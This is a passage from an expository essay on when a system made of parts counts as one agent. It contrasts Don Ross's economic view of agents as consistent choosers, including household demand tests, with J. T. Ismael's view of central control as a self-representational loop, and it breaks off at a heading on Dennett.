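# Central control as a test of whether a system is one agent

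## What it means for many parts to act as one agent

An agent, in the broadest sense, is a system whose goals explain what it does. Nearly every such system consists of parts, such as cells, organs or employees, that also have their own activities. Philosophers, biologists and economists disagree about when such a collection is one agent and when it is only many processes whose joint result looks like a decision. Under one test, the whole is a single agent if information from the parts flows into a centre and the centre directs the parts. The test has no standard wording, and writers who use it mean different things by a centre. Some accounts of agency don't require a centre.

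An insect, a neuron, a person and a firm show why the question is hard.

A fruit fly walking towards a bruised peach looks like one animal pursuing one goal. It has about 140,000 neurons in its brain and another 20,000 in its nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, and each of its six legs has to adjust to the ground beneath it. The walk might come from a central pathway that perceives, chooses and coordinates, or from many small control circuits with only loose links between them. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, used a wiring map of the whole system and reached a conclusion closer to the second possibility. Baran, Obidziński and Hohol (2025), in *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions*, propose that insects do more than react by reflex, and that they suppress automatic responses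 and switch between strategies much as people do.

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and sends a pulse of its own when the collected signal is strong enough. Some researchers credit the cell with goals, though hardly anyone credits its branches and membrane channels with them. The philosopher and economist Don Ross (2012) notes in *The Economic Agent* that in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains compare rewards, neurons and groups of neurons may count as agents. Because a neuron is also part of a larger system, we can ask both whether the cell is one agent and whether many cells together are.

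Suppose a person resolves on Sunday to save money and spends it on Friday. One body did both, but it is less obvious whether one agent did, and looking at the brain does not settle the question. *The Decentralized Self*, a teaching page from OpenEvo, describes the brain as the seat of human agency and adds that its neurons behave in a highly decentralised way. Psychologists use "cognitive control" to mean the processes that help people pursue goals despite resistance or uncertainty. In *Neural dynamics of cognitive control*, Zhou, Ochsner and Bassett (2025) consider it a distributed brain process that is not fully understood, and they examine how different models explain which brain regions act as controllers.

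The firm is the most familiar case and perhaps the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a supermarket chain raises the price of milk in 400 shops on the same morning. Head office may have set the price, or 400 managers facing the same wholesale bill may each have looked at the shop across the road and made the same calculation. "The chain raised its prices" is true either way. Firms also contain people with goals of their own. Ross points out that when a firm stops behaving like a single agent, economists typically explain its behaviour by splitting it into parts, such as a chief executive and shareholders who want different things.

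These cases nest. Firms contain people and people contain neurons, so counting a firm as an agent does not rule out counting its employees as agents too. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, hold that agency comes in degrees, which depend on how many layers of directing structure a system has inside it and how deep they go. They distinguish agency from goal-directedness, which on their view comes from structures outside the thing that pursues the goal. An ant following a scent trail laid by other ants would presumably be goal-directed in their sense, while its degree of agency would depend on how much of the direction comes from within the ant.

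### The basic terms

The definition of an **agent** as a system whose goals explain what it does is deliberately weak, because the stricter definitions are part of what is in dispute. *Taxonomy of agents*, a survey of how several sciences model agents, calls the word "woefully under-specified". Davis (2001), in *Agent identity in economics*, similarly complains that economists constantly refer to agents without defining agency sharply. An everyday example of an agent is a dog that finds the kitchen door shut and goes round through the garden to reach its bowl. Its goal of reaching the bowl explains both the route it tried first and the one it took.

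**Feedback control** is an arrangement that measures some quantity, compares it with a target, acts to shrink the difference and then measures again. A driver who wants to stay 40 metres behind the next car eases off the accelerator when the gap closes to 30 and speeds up when it opens to 50. The driver doesn't have to predict what the car in front will do, because each new measurement allows a correction for whatever it did. The blog Slate Star Codex uses this example in a review of a book by Powers, who explained behaviour in terms of such loops. The review also discusses where the target comes from. On an icy road the driver keeps a much longer distance, which other parts of the brain set and the loop then maintains.

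This matters for the test because a system can have feedback control without a central controller. A feedback loop can sit entirely within one leg, and a thousand loops can run side by side without any of them receiving its target from a central controller. A refrigerator also has a feedback loop, which shows how little the weak definition of an agent excludes.

**Central control** is an arrangement in which one process gathers information from many parts and directs them. At a taxi company, for example, drivers radio in their positions, customers phone the office, and a dispatcher uses both to tell each driver where to go.

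Under **distributed control**, each part responds to local conditions and no process directs the whole. Without a dispatcher, the same drivers would cruise for fares, drifting towards the station before a train arrives and away from streets that already have too many cabs. From the air, this fleet might look much like the dispatched one, with cabs concentrated where the customers are. Most real fleets probably mix central and distributed control, since even dispatched drivers choose their lanes and brake for pedestrians without asking the dispatcher.

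The **locus of control** is the place or process that directs behaviour. In the first fleet it is the dispatcher's desk, and the second fleet as a whole has none. The definition includes "process" because a locus can be spread across several places, as it would be if dispatching software running on machines in different cities did the desk's job. The philosopher J. T. Ismael (2010), in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, describes a system that organises itself from the bottom up as one with "no central locus of information and control".

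An **effector** is a part through which a system acts. When someone unlocks a door, the effectors are the muscles that turn the key. For the taxi company they are the cabs, and for a manufacturer they might include the sales offices. Biologists use the term fairly broadly. Bates and colleagues' effector neurons are the cells that drive muscles, the cells that release hormones and the neurons that run to the internal organs. An observer can look at the effectors for evidence of whether control is central or distributed. If one process directs the whole system, its influence has to reach the effectors, and an investigator can try to trace it back from them.

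### A personality trait with the same name

Psychologists use "locus of control" in a quite different sense, for people's beliefs about what causes the events of their lives. Julian Rotter introduced the concept in the 1950s, and the monograph *Generalized expectancies for internal versus external control of reinforcement* (1966) uses his terms in its title. The textbook chapter *Rotter and Mischel* quotes a definition in which some people attribute these events to their own conduct and qualities, and others attribute them to something else. For example, a student with an internal locus of control explains a bad exam result by too little work, while a student with an external one blames the teacher or bad luck.

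The trait is a person's belief about what causes the events in their life. The question about agents concerns how a system works, whether or not it has beliefs. The two students' nervous systems may be organised in exactly the same way, and a firm or a neuron has no score on Rotter's scale. The two topics are easy to confuse because they share so much vocabulary. *Locus of Control and the Preference for Agency* (Caliendo, Cobb-Clark and colleagues, 2023) has both key words in its title, but it is about the trait and how it influences decisions in a delegation experiment.

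### Three questions

Arguments about whether a system is one agent often run three questions together.

- **Is the behaviour consistent?** That is, do the things the system does fit together as the pursuit of one set of goals? Someone who pays to swap an apple for a pear and a minute later, with nothing else changed, pays to swap it back is not consistent in this sense. An observer can look for such reversals from outside.
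- **Does a central process produce the behaviour?** This is about mechanism. Watching the behaviour may give hints, but an answer normally requires a look inside, or an experiment that disturbs one part and follows what happens to the others.
- **Can an outsider change the whole by addressing one point?** Ismael gives the example of a legislature that wants Walmart to take bullets off its shelves. It does not visit every shop. It orders the central office, which arranges the rest. Similarly, a cook who wants a helper in the kitchen speaks to the person and leaves the fingers to follow. An ant colony offers no such point of contact.

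The three answers differ in some systems, but they agree in familiar cases, which is probably why people confuse the questions. A good restaurant kitchen, for example, sends out the same dish every night, the head chef directs the work, and a waiter with a special request needs to tell only the chef.

Starfish behave consistently without a brain. They pursue prey and flee from predators in what Ross calls "highly rational ways", which he attributes to the fit between their motor systems and their surroundings. Having no brain is not quite the same as having no central process, but the example shows that consistent behaviour alone does not prove that a system has one. Central control does not guarantee consistent behaviour either. If a general countermands on Tuesday what he ordered on Monday, his army is under central command on both days, but its movements over the week may serve no single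 aim.

A system can also have a point of contact without having a centre. A shout of "fire" at one door can empty a theatre, although no process in the crowd gathers information and directs the people in it. Each person reacts to the shout or to neighbours who are already moving. The shout has less influence than the legislature has over Walmart, because it can produce little besides flight, whereas a central office can carry out an order that nobody has given before. So a point of contact is evidence of a centre only if it accepts many different instructions and works out the details of each. Conversely, a system can have a centre that outsiders cannot reach. When a ship's radio fails, the officers keep steering by their charts, and nobody on shore can redirect them.

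*Developmental increases in white matter network controllability*, a study of brain wiring, distinguishes external control, which acts on a system from outside, from internal control, which is a feature of the system itself. (This is unrelated to Rotter's internal and external locus of control.) A point of contact allows external control, while a central process is one form of internal control. If a surgeon's electrode or a minister's order can move the whole system from one spot, that does not yet show that the system normally directs itself from there.

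Ross and Ismael ask different questions and reach opposite verdicts on several of the cases. Ross treats insects as the standard agents. In *Why people are atypical agents* (2002), he argues that simple goal-directed systems are better prototypes of agents than adult humans, and that people are agents only by extension, as countries or corporations are. Ismael groups people with ships and with armies under central command, and contrasts them with insect colonies.

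Some of this conflict may be verbal. Ross mostly asks whether behaviour is consistent and Ismael mostly asks what process produces it, so each could be right about their own question. Their examples also sometimes differ, since Ross's standard agent is a single bug and Ismael's main contrast is the colony. OpenEvo defines decentralised causes partly by the lack of a central agent in control. For anyone who makes central control part of the definition of "agent" in this way, the central-control test is true by definition, and they can learn nothing about ants or firms from it.

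The dispute probably isn't only about how to define "agent", though. Ross also writes, in *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves* (2006), that individual people are systems under distributed control, while Ismael writes that a central subsystem in the head guides the human body. These appear to be rival claims about how people work, and no definition of "agent" makes both true. They might still be compatible if Ross is describing the many interests that compete within a person and Ismael is describing how a person's limbs move together. Whether that reading holds up depends on what each of them means by control and what would count as evidence for it.

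## Agency as consistent choice

Ross takes his concept of an agent from economics, and it does not involve control. He defines an agent as "a reference point for ascription of a utility function". A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for the options that the chooser likes better. A reference point is only an entry in whatever list an economist draws up for an analysis, so the definition depends almost entirely on the utility function. Any unit whose choices fit such a function is an agent, whether it is a wasp or a country such as Belgium.

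Economists once thought of agents as more human. For William Stanley Jevons, who helped found modern price theory in the 1870s, an agent was a man seeking pleasant sensations, or at least the side of him that cared about material goods. Later economists dropped sensations from the theory, and by the 1940s Paul Samuelson was deriving utility functions from observed demand without asking what went on inside the buyers. Ross argues that many economists kept assuming, mostly from habit, that each agent corresponds to one human body, although their theory no longer depended on it.

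### What the axioms require

Two axioms govern an agent's preferences. Ross takes them from a textbook by the economist Ariel Rubinstein.

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or ranks them equal.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z.

A function U represents these preferences if U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when the agent likes x at least as well as y. If the list of options is finite, the two axioms guarantee that such a function exists. One such function gives each option a score equal to the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. Someone who prefers staying at home to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, gets the scores 3, 2 and 1. Only the order matters, so 300, 2 and 0 would represent the same preferences.

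For infinite lists of options, consistency guarantees a utility function only if a further condition holds. A shopper might always take the basket with more bread, however small the difference, and compare the wine only to break a tie. Her choices are consistent, but if the quantities vary continuously, no utility function represents them. The definition therefore excludes at least one kind of consistent chooser.

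The **weak axiom of revealed preference** concerns choices rather than rankings. In its usual form, someone who takes x when y is also available never takes y when x is also available. In Ross's version, an agent that gives up y plus some further cost to get x will never give up x plus that cost to get y.

Maurice, a character invented by the philosopher John Broome, shows how a chooser can fall foul of these rules. Offered Rome or mountaineering, Maurice picks Rome. Offered home or Rome, he stays at home. Offered mountaineering or home, he goes mountaineering. His preferences are complete, since he has an answer every time, but they are not transitive. A utility function would need

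U(home) > U(Rome) > U(mountaineering) > U(home),

and no number is larger than itself.

These three answers don't yet break the weak axiom, because Maurice has faced each pair only once. He will break it if he has to choose from all three holidays at once. If he picks Rome, he chooses it over home, although he chose home when those were the only two options. Picking home or mountaineering would break the axiom in the same way.

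Suppose Maurice holds a mountaineering ticket and will pay £10 for any swap he likes. He pays to change it for a ticket to Rome, pays again to stay at home, and pays a third time to go mountaineering. He now holds the ticket he started with and is £30 poorer. Ross's wording rules this out, because Maurice gave up mountaineering and £10 for Rome in the first swap and then, over the next two, in effect gave up Rome and £20 for mountaineering.

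### From insects to countries

Ross's case for treating insects as the standard agents, and people as something closer to countries, runs like this:

1. Economic theory contains no claim about what sorts of thing agents are. Anything that fits the axioms is an agent for as long as it fits them.
2. A whole insect fits one stable utility function fairly well.
3. People reverse their preferences.
4. A new utility function means a new agent.
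5. So a person is one agent only for stretches of time, as a country is.

How economists work supports the claim about theory. They regularly treat households as agents, and in much macroeconomics they model a country's population as a single agent. Ross's best example comes from trade. Since the 1960s economists have predicted the flow of goods between two countries from their incomes, their populations and the distance between them. They call this a gravity model because large and close countries attract more trade. For many years the model predicted trade well but had no theory behind it. Then a derivation published in 2001 showed why countries seeking the best return on their resources would trade in roughly this pattern. Economists who found it persuasive did not ask for a further derivation in which the agents were firms or people.

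Decades of experiments in behavioural economics suggest that people often choose inconsistently. Subjects choose differently when the same options are worded differently. They abandon plans as a temptation gets closer, a sign of what psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. Their preferences also shift with those of the people around them. Ross concludes that human beings "briefly instantiate particular economic agents only episodically".

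A country does something similar when one coalition of lobbies and politicians keeps tariffs low and the next one raises them. Under each coalition, the country has a consistent aim. Ross adds that complex agents, such as people, are not made up of simple, insect-like ones. Ross uses the insect only as a clear case for defining the terms before applying them to harder cases.

The claim about insects has the least support. In 2006, Ross justified it by saying that a bug's life contains no apparent preference reversals to complicate the model, and he cited his own earlier work for the argument rather than experiments on what insects choose. The cabbage white butterfly is an awkward case for the claim because it eats cabbage leaves as a caterpillar and drinks nectar as an adult. If a new utility function means a new agent, one agent has replaced another inside the same insect.

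Ross could reply that a single utility function can take account of life stage, ranking cabbage highest for the larva and nectar highest for the adult. That seems reasonable, but then it is not clear why the utility function of the person who saves on Sunday and spends on Friday shouldn't take account of the day of the week.

### How finely to describe the options

Maurice can defend himself in the same way. Mountains frighten him and sightseeing bores him, but he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. There is nothing cowardly about staying at home when the alternative is Rome. He therefore has four options, and he ranks them without any cycle:

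home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering.

This defence works for Maurice, but it would also work for anybody. If the description of an option can include the date and the alternatives, no option comes up twice, and any record of choices is consistent with having a utility function. Every person would then be one agent from birth to death, and so would a committee that settled each item by tossing a coin. Ross's contrast between insects and people would disappear, because nothing would count as a preference reversal.

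Standard decision theory does not seem able to forbid such descriptions. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017), which answers an argument of Broome's, points out that the theory assumes the description of a problem already captures what matters to the agent. Its axioms therefore can't determine whether a given description is legitimate, and any limit has to come from outside them.

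Ross thinks economists may call anything an agent if doing so improves their predictions and fits with other established models. By that standard, "cabbage while a larva" is a good description of an insect's choices, because a biologist can see which stage the insect has reached and predict its next meal. "Saving, except when I feel like spending" is a bad description if nobody can predict when the feeling will come.

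The standard helps people as well as caterpillars count as single agents. Many human reversals are predictable, since an observer can often see the temptation getting closer. Ross grants that economists can, at least in principle, accommodate many of these findings with more elaborate valuation functions, so that a person maximises within one framing of a choice if not across all of them. The experiments therefore don't require treating a person as many agents. An economist can use one agent with a complicated function or several with simple functions, and should presumably prefer whichever predicts better. Ross is left with a difference of degree between insects and people, which is still useful but less striking than the comparison with countries suggests.

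Ross has an answer for anyone who insists that a person is one agent however inconsistent their choices are. He says economists have good techniques for small, local contradictions, but if a system's supposed goals contradict each other everywhere, he doubts that anyone could have evidence that it is pursuing goals. A man who carries bricks across a yard all morning and carries them back all afternoon may want the exercise. If he also pays one neighbour to help him and another to stop him, an observer soon runs out of goals that could explain his behaviour.

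This is a good answer to people who assume that every human body contains one lasting agent, because it shows that they need evidence. It is weaker against someone willing to examine how the system is controlled. A taxi company's radio log might show that a single dispatcher had sent the cabs on all their contradictory errands. The errands would then have a common source but still reveal no goal. On Ross's definition this fleet is not an agent, but a test that required only central control would count it as one.

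### Control as a cause of consistency

In Ross's account, central control can therefore explain why a system chooses consistently, but the system would be just as much an agent if something else explained it. Ross describes the human control system as "too decentralized" to produce the relentless consistency that the axioms require. This causal claim can't be a full explanation even on his own view, because his brainless starfish behave consistently. He also argues that outside pressures such as competition may keep a large firm following a profitable strategy that no person or machine ever worked out, and that exists only in the combined habits of its branch offices. If decentralisation makes people inconsistent but not starfish, some other difference between them must matter too, perhaps that people face a much wider range of situations.

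Ross sets one condition on how a complex system must work to show agency. It must integrate information stably enough to shield itself, up to a point, from disturbances. This doesn't require a centre, because integration can happen in many places together. In the same paper, Ross deliberately defines a control system broadly, as any set of causes that responds to an agent's strategic situation and influences the other players only through that agent's strategy. These causes may lie inside or outside the body, so a diary and an alarm clock that keep someone to her plans could be part of her control system.

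### What happens to the individual

The economist John Davis makes a different complaint, that this way of thinking loses the individual person. He thinks the trouble starts well before Ross. In *Identity, Capabilities, and Changing Economics*, he describes how the concept of identity came into economics when economists equated a person's identity with their utility function. He judges such proposals by two tests, which Bigo explains in *Ontology and the Individual*. A theory of the individual should let us tell individuals apart at any one time and recognise the same individual later, after changes.

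A utility function is a poor way to tell agents apart or to recognise the same agent later. In a perfectly competitive market, as Ross models it, all the agents have the same kind of function and differ only in whose profits they seek, so the modeller has to assume from the start that they are distinct. Recognising the same agent later is harder still. If a woman gives up meat at forty, her preferences have changed, and by Ross's rule a new agent has replaced the old one.

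In his review of Ross's 2005 book, Davis says that he and Ross both think defenders of mainstream economics need a new concept of the economic agent. The two men disagree about whether that concept can still describe an individual human being.

Ross traces the disagreement to an inference. If economic agents are individual human selves, and individual willpower is not the main cause of how people behave, then selves seem to contribute nothing to economic explanation. Davis rejects this conclusion and blames the theory of agents. Ross also rejects the conclusion, but he keeps the theory and denies that its agents were ever supposed to be selves. A self, on his account, is a story about a person that the person and those around them write together. The story makes the person predictable enough for others to deal with, and others reward them for keeping to it. The woman who gave up meat is the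 same self and organism as before, but a new economic agent.

Ross answers the complaint to the extent that his account does not eliminate people. But "agent" no longer refers to what most people have in mind when they ask who made or broke a promise. His account also gives the self a large role. If the story really steadies behaviour, it must somehow affect the person's decisions, and the axioms don't help us find out how.

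### One agent or two in a household budget

The dispute so far has relied on hypothetical choosers and general claims about species. Household spending is better evidence, because choosing by a utility function produces patterns in spending that statisticians can look for.

Suppose the price of coffee rises by £1 a kilo, and a household that receives just enough extra money to make up for it buys 200 grams more tea a month. If the household has one utility function and the price changes are small, it must buy 200 grams more coffee a month when tea rises by £1 a kilo instead, with the same kind of compensation. This isn't obvious from anything about tea or coffee, but it follows mathematically from having a single utility function.

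Let e be the smallest sum with which the household can reach a given level of utility at given prices. When the price p(i) of good i goes up slightly, e goes up in proportion to the amount of i that the household buys, so that amount equals ∂e/∂p(i). Its response to the price of another good j is then

S(i, j) = ∂²e / ∂p(i)∂p(j).

The order of differentiation makes no difference, so S(i, j) = S(j, i). Economists call the table of all these responses the Slutsky matrix, and this property is its symmetry. Nobody has to observe utility to check it, because

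S(i, j) = ∂q(i)/∂p(j) + q(j) · ∂q(i)/∂m,

where q is the quantity bought and m is total spending. Spending data can supply estimates of everything on the right-hand side.

A couple with different tastes does not usually have a single utility function. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, asked how such a couple would spend its money if it spent efficiently, so that no other use of the same money would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. The couple would act as though it were maximising a weighted sum of the partners' utility functions, with weights that may change with prices.

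This gives prices a second route to the shopping basket. Dearer petrol might weaken the say of the partner who drives to work, and the household would then buy less of everything that this partner especially likes. Dearer bread might shift the balance as well, by a larger or smaller amount, but the purchases would move in the same proportions. In symbols,

S(i, j) = Σ(i, j) + u(i) · v(j).

Here Σ is symmetric, v(j) is how far the price of good j shifts the balance between the partners, and u(i) is how much purchases of good i respond to such a shift. The added part has rank one, meaning that its columns are all multiples of a single column. This condition is weaker than symmetry and holds automatically with fewer than five goods, but real data can violate it when there are five or more. In a household with k members, the rank of the added part is at most k − 1.

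Browning and Chiappori applied both conditions to a series of Canadian surveys of household expenditure. They could not reject symmetry for people living alone, but they rejected it for couples. They also rejected income pooling for couples, the prediction that only a household's total income matters, so that moving £100 a month from one partner's pay to the other's would not change what the couple buys. They then tested the weaker conditions on the couples and did not reject any of them.

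Single people appear to spend like one agent and couples like two, but there are reasons for caution. A condition may pass a test because the data are noisy, although the surveys were good enough to reject symmetry for couples. A rejection may result from the formula the statistician chose for demand. Gunsilius and Sithole (2025), in *Nonparametric Testability of Slutsky Symmetry*, examine whether symmetry can be tested without such a formula. People who live together may also differ from people who live alone in ways unrelated to the size of the household. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, calls it a "controversial assumption" that preferences stay the same between single life and life as a couple, and develops a way to test it.

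The result for single people is a problem for Ross. If people resemble countries more than insects, someone living alone might be expected to fail the one-agent test much as a couple does. He has a fair defence, because a budget survey adds up spending over a period, so someone who was thrifty on Sunday and extravagant on Friday would appear moderate. The test is good at finding steady conflicts whose balance shifts with prices, and many conflicts within a person may not be like that. But to use this defence, he has to accept that a single person is quite a good agent over a whole budget and for the purposes of consumer economics.

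Economists also have a principled reason to split households into people. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, observe that one can criticize treating a household as one agent because it departs from methodological individualism, the view that economic explanations should begin with individual people. Ross thinks economists' habit of splitting households and firms this way is the best argument for regarding people as the standard agents, but it does not persuade him. He would be convinced if economists generally preferred models with human agents to other models that work well, and he finds no such preference in the economics of trade.

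### What choices leave hidden

The household test counts sets of preferences, not centres of control. Browning and Chiappori assume that the outcome is efficient but make no assumption about how the couple reaches it. The partners may argue over every purchase, or one of them may do all the shopping and carefully weigh the wishes of both. In the second case the household has a centre, but its spending can follow the same two-person pattern. A household passes as a single agent if one partner always gets their way. It also passes if both members want it to buy exactly the same things, whoever does the buying.

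Orderly behaviour is even weaker evidence when many choosers are involved. Demand for a good generally falls as its price rises. As Ross notes, Gary Becker showed in 1962 that this happens even if no shopper calculates well, because a higher price leaves households able to afford less.

Consistent choices can also hide gaps in a chooser's preferences. Someone may have no view about which of two careers is better, pick one because both are acceptable, and stick to it for thirty years. She looks to an observer as though she preferred it all along. *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the general point that the path a chooser follows does not show which other plans it would have accepted at the start.

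If we sensibly limit how finely we describe the options, choice data can still show that no single utility function accounts for what a system does. If we assume efficiency, they can show roughly how many sets of preferences we need instead. They can also give some evidence about the process inside the system. If a household's purchases change when the same income goes into a different partner's bank account, the decision must depend in some way on who holds the money. But choice data don't show who made the decision, or whether any one person did. To learn that, someone would have to trace the purchases back to whoever decided on them.

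## Central control as a kind of organisation

Ismael starts with the process inside a system, then moves to its behaviour. She sorts orderly systems by where their order comes from. In **self-organisation**, the parts affect one another locally, and the whole becomes orderly without anything directing them. In **self-governance**, a central model of the system and its surroundings steers the parts. She thinks that only self-governing systems literally have goals and work out how to reach them, while the rest at most behave as if they did.

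### One cycle on a ship

Her main example of self-governance is a ship, by which she means the hull, the instruments, the computers and the crew together. It navigates in cycles. With a few details filled in, one cycle goes like this:

1. **Readings.** One sailor takes the bearing of a lighthouse and another measures the depth of the water. Each passes on a figure and goes back to the same instrument.
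2. **Self-location.** An officer or a computer turns the figures into a position and marks it on the map, which already shows the coast, the rocks and the harbour.
3. **Choice of course.** The officers compare the ship's position with its destination, consider the possible routes and pick one.
4. **Commands.** Orders go to the helm and the engine room, where the crew can carry them out without knowing the reason for them.
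5. **New readings.** The ship has moved, partly because of those orders. The lighthouse now lies in a different direction, and the sailors measure again.

Suppose the harbour is 20 miles due north, and a current that nobody on board knows about carries the ship east at 2 knots. After the ship has headed north at 10 knots for an hour, the new readings show that it is 10 miles further north and 2 miles too far east. The officers order a course about 11 degrees west of north. They will have to correct it again later because the current is still running, but they can do so without knowing that the current exists.

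The driver who keeps a distance from the next car can do that much. The ship's officers can also look at the map before giving the order, see that the new course would run onto a sandbank, and choose another.

Ismael calls this cycle the **self-representational loop**. It is a loop because the commands at one stage help cause the readings at the next, so information about what the ship has just done returns to the map.

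Nobody on board needs to know the whole plan. Ismael (2006) illustrates this in *Saving the Baby* by supposing that the sailors are automatons, which recognise an order by its form but don't understand it. She then removes the officers and lets the computer choose the course. The ship still navigates, so a captain can't be essential to its having a centre. She identifies the centre with the map, because readings from all over the ship change the map, and the map affects what the rudder and the engines do.

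The map doesn't have to be in one place either. Like the dispatching software in the taxi example, it can be spread over several computers, and the screen in the main cabin then only lets people watch. The ship could be under central control even if a search found no room where decisions happen. This makes the theory harder to refute by looking inside a system, but also harder to confirm.

### What the centre has to do

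Turning the day's readings into a map requires something to relate them to one another. A basket of paper slips with the readings on them would only collect them. Ismael compares this work to that of a detective with several witnesses. One heard a bang and another saw a flash, and the detective works out that they noticed the same event, although neither could have reported this. Putting everything into one frame also exposes conflicts. If the lighthouse bearing places the ship east of a reef and the depth places it to the west, the conflict needs settling before anyone can choose a course.

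The centre also has to convert the information into a form that separates facts about the world from facts about the system's own position. Sailing directions such as "turn left when the church disappears behind the hill" mix the two, so they help only a ship on that route. A chart gives the positions of the church and the hill without assuming where the reader is. If a storm blows a ship fifty miles off its route, the crew can still use the chart once they have worked out where they are. The main advantage Ismael claims for self-governance is that the system can use information from other times and places, with its current position determining which parts of that information matter.

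The model must also stay in contact with the parts. Let m be the state of the map and x the state of the ship, and suppose that updates come so fast that the stages of the cycle run together. Leaving out the wind and the current, we get a pair of coupled equations:

dm/dt = f(m, x)

dx/dt = g(x, m)

Each rate of change depends on both states, so we can't work out the future of the map or the ship by itself. Ismael mentions two pendulums on the same wall, each of which disturbs the other through the wall. By contrast, a clockmaker's decisions shape a clock, but after it leaves the workshop neither influences the other. She thinks that if mutual influence were the only connection between systems, it would be a matter of convenience whether we called a system self-governed or governed from outside.

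Coupled pendulums govern nothing, so coupling can't be enough for self-governance, but requiring it does rule out plans that somebody made beforehand and left to run. *Does physics make us free?*, Deng and Landsman's review of Ismael's 2016 book, quotes a shorter definition of self-governing systems as "complex systems whose global behaviour is guided by a subsystem". Taken alone, this might cover a player piano, whose paper roll directs every hammer, even though the roll receives nothing from the hammers and would keep turning the same way if half the strings had snapped. The book does seem to include influence in both directions. Hoefer's 2016 review, *How Physics Makes Us Free*, describes the book's model of a person as a corporation with an executive committee, which has good but imperfect access to what is going on inside and outside the corporation and sends its decisions back down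 to the departments.

The last of Ismael's marks is a single point of contact, such as the retailer's head office. On the ship, it is the destination, which a shipping company can change if it wants its cargo in another port. Ismael thinks guerrilla armies are so hard to defeat because they have no single point of contact.

### Order without a centre

Ismael recommends self-organisation as the default explanation for orderly behaviour in nature. She grants that it has no generally accepted definition, so she relies on well-studied cases.

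In a laser, excited atoms in a crystal such as ruby give off light waves that are out of step at first. Each wave can hit other excited atoms, which amplify it, and when the light is strong enough the atoms begin to oscillate together and produce one regular wave. This wave then keeps the atoms in step. The physicist Hermann Haken calls it an order parameter, meaning a quantity that describes the state of the whole and constrains what each part does.

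Slime moulds do something similar with chemistry. Their cells live separately until food runs short, then release a substance called cAMP. Cells that detect it release more, until its concentration forms a spiral pattern. Each cell moves towards higher concentrations, so the cells collect at the centre of the spiral, where they form a stalk with a cap that scatters spores. Each cell needs only to respond to the cAMP around it, without any information about where the others are, although from above the gathering looks centrally directed.

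The laser and the slime mould, like the ship, have feedback between the whole and its parts. The local concentration of cAMP in the slime mould carries information about where the other cells are, but only in the thin sense that it varies with their positions. Ismael even allows that we could think of such a field as a distributed model that the system has of itself.

On her account, the slime mould lacks a stage between the field and the cells' movements. The field acts on each cell directly and always in the same way. Nothing combines today's concentrations with a record of where the last gathering went wrong. On a ship, by contrast, last week's report of a wreck can change today's course, even though no instrument on board currently detects the wreck.

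The extra stage takes work, because someone or something has to keep the map up to date and reason with it. Ismael therefore expects self-governing systems to send only a small part of their behaviour through the loop. The human heart beats without it, and a good helmsman makes small adjustments to the wheel without plotting them on a chart. She doubts that a system could direct everything centrally, since the central process probably has to depend on parts that organise themselves.

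### Fast re-planning and slow conditioning

The practical benefit of the loop is in how a system's responses change. A **response function** maps each stimulus to the response the system would give at that moment. Ismael calls the function attuned to some feature of the world if it changes when that feature changes. Worn brakes respond differently from new ones, and a frog responds differently from the egg it grew from, but these changes don't track the outside world. Conditioning, in which rewards and failures strengthen or weaken a response, does track it, but only gradually.

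Imagine two robot carts that carry meals through a hospital. Both regularly reach the same junction, which looks the same on every trip. The scoring cart learns by conditioning. It keeps a score for each turning and takes the one with the higher score. If the meal reaches its patient, that score moves a fifth of the way towards 1, and if it doesn't, a fifth of the way towards 0. The patient's ward has long been on the left, so left has a score of 1, while right has 0.3 from some early trials. Then the ward moves to the right-hand corridor. After n failed trips the score for left is

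0.8ⁿ

and this first falls below 0.3 when n = 6. Six meals go astray before the cart turns right.

The mapping cart tracks its own position and the ward's on a floor plan. A nurse enters the ward's new location, and the cart turns right on its next trip, even though the junction looks the same as it did the day before and the cart has had no failures to learn from.

Six lost meals may be acceptable if the ward moves once in ten years. But if every meal is for a different patient, some on the left and some on the right, the scores will never be much use. Ismael says that, in general, conditioning works when the relevant feature changes slowly compared with the time it takes to learn. A freely moving system changes location too quickly for that, so she concludes that it has to represent its location explicitly. She also discusses robots from Rodney Brooks's laboratory at MIT, which combined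 many fast reflexes and coped well with a wide range of surroundings. In her view, they could not carry out complicated plans over time without an added self-representational loop.

Learning speed alone is a poor guide, although Ismael uses it to separate conditioned systems from flexible ones. If the scoring cart's scores moved four-fifths of the way towards the result after each trip, one failure would lower the score for left to 0.2, and the cart would turn right on its second attempt. It would have learned quickly without a map. A better sign is that the mapping cart can change its response to the junction because of something it learned elsewhere, without having to fail first.

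Even a system that changes its responses without ever failing may have no model of itself. A machine that sells £2 drinks gives nothing for the first pound coin and a can for the second. Its response to the same stimulus changes within seconds, and the change tracks a fact outside the machine, how much the customer has paid. So a response function that changes in real time isn't enough for self-governance, because the loop also has to cause the change.

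The vending machine also raises a problem, because whether its response function changed depends on how we describe the stimuli. We could count "first coin" and "second coin" as different stimuli, and then the function never changed. We could do the same for the mapping cart by counting "junction while the plan has the ward on the right" as a separate stimulus. Ross's account of agency faced the same problem with Maurice's holidays.

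Ismael faces a version of this problem herself. She starts from Herbert Simon's observation that an ant's path is complicated because the ground is complicated, though the ant may follow simple rules. She suggests that if the stimulus varies in three ways, so does the ant's response. A self-governing system's response can vary in more ways than its stimulus, because the response also depends on the system's goals and on what it has stored. This looks like a test we could apply from outside, by comparing the complexity of a system's input with that of its output.

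In a footnote, however, she gives up on using this as a positive test. The comparison works only for deterministic systems, because a fruit machine can give many different results for identical pulls of the lever without governing itself. More seriously, nobody has a neutral way to measure the complexity of a stimulus. Counting every physical difference would include too much, because two different patterns of activity in the eye's receptors may look the same to the person. The measure should count only differences available to the system, but she thinks nobody has yet explained what "available" means without assuming the answer.

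This is a significant concession. Without such a measure, complicated behaviour can't confirm that there is a map inside.

### Dennett's challenge

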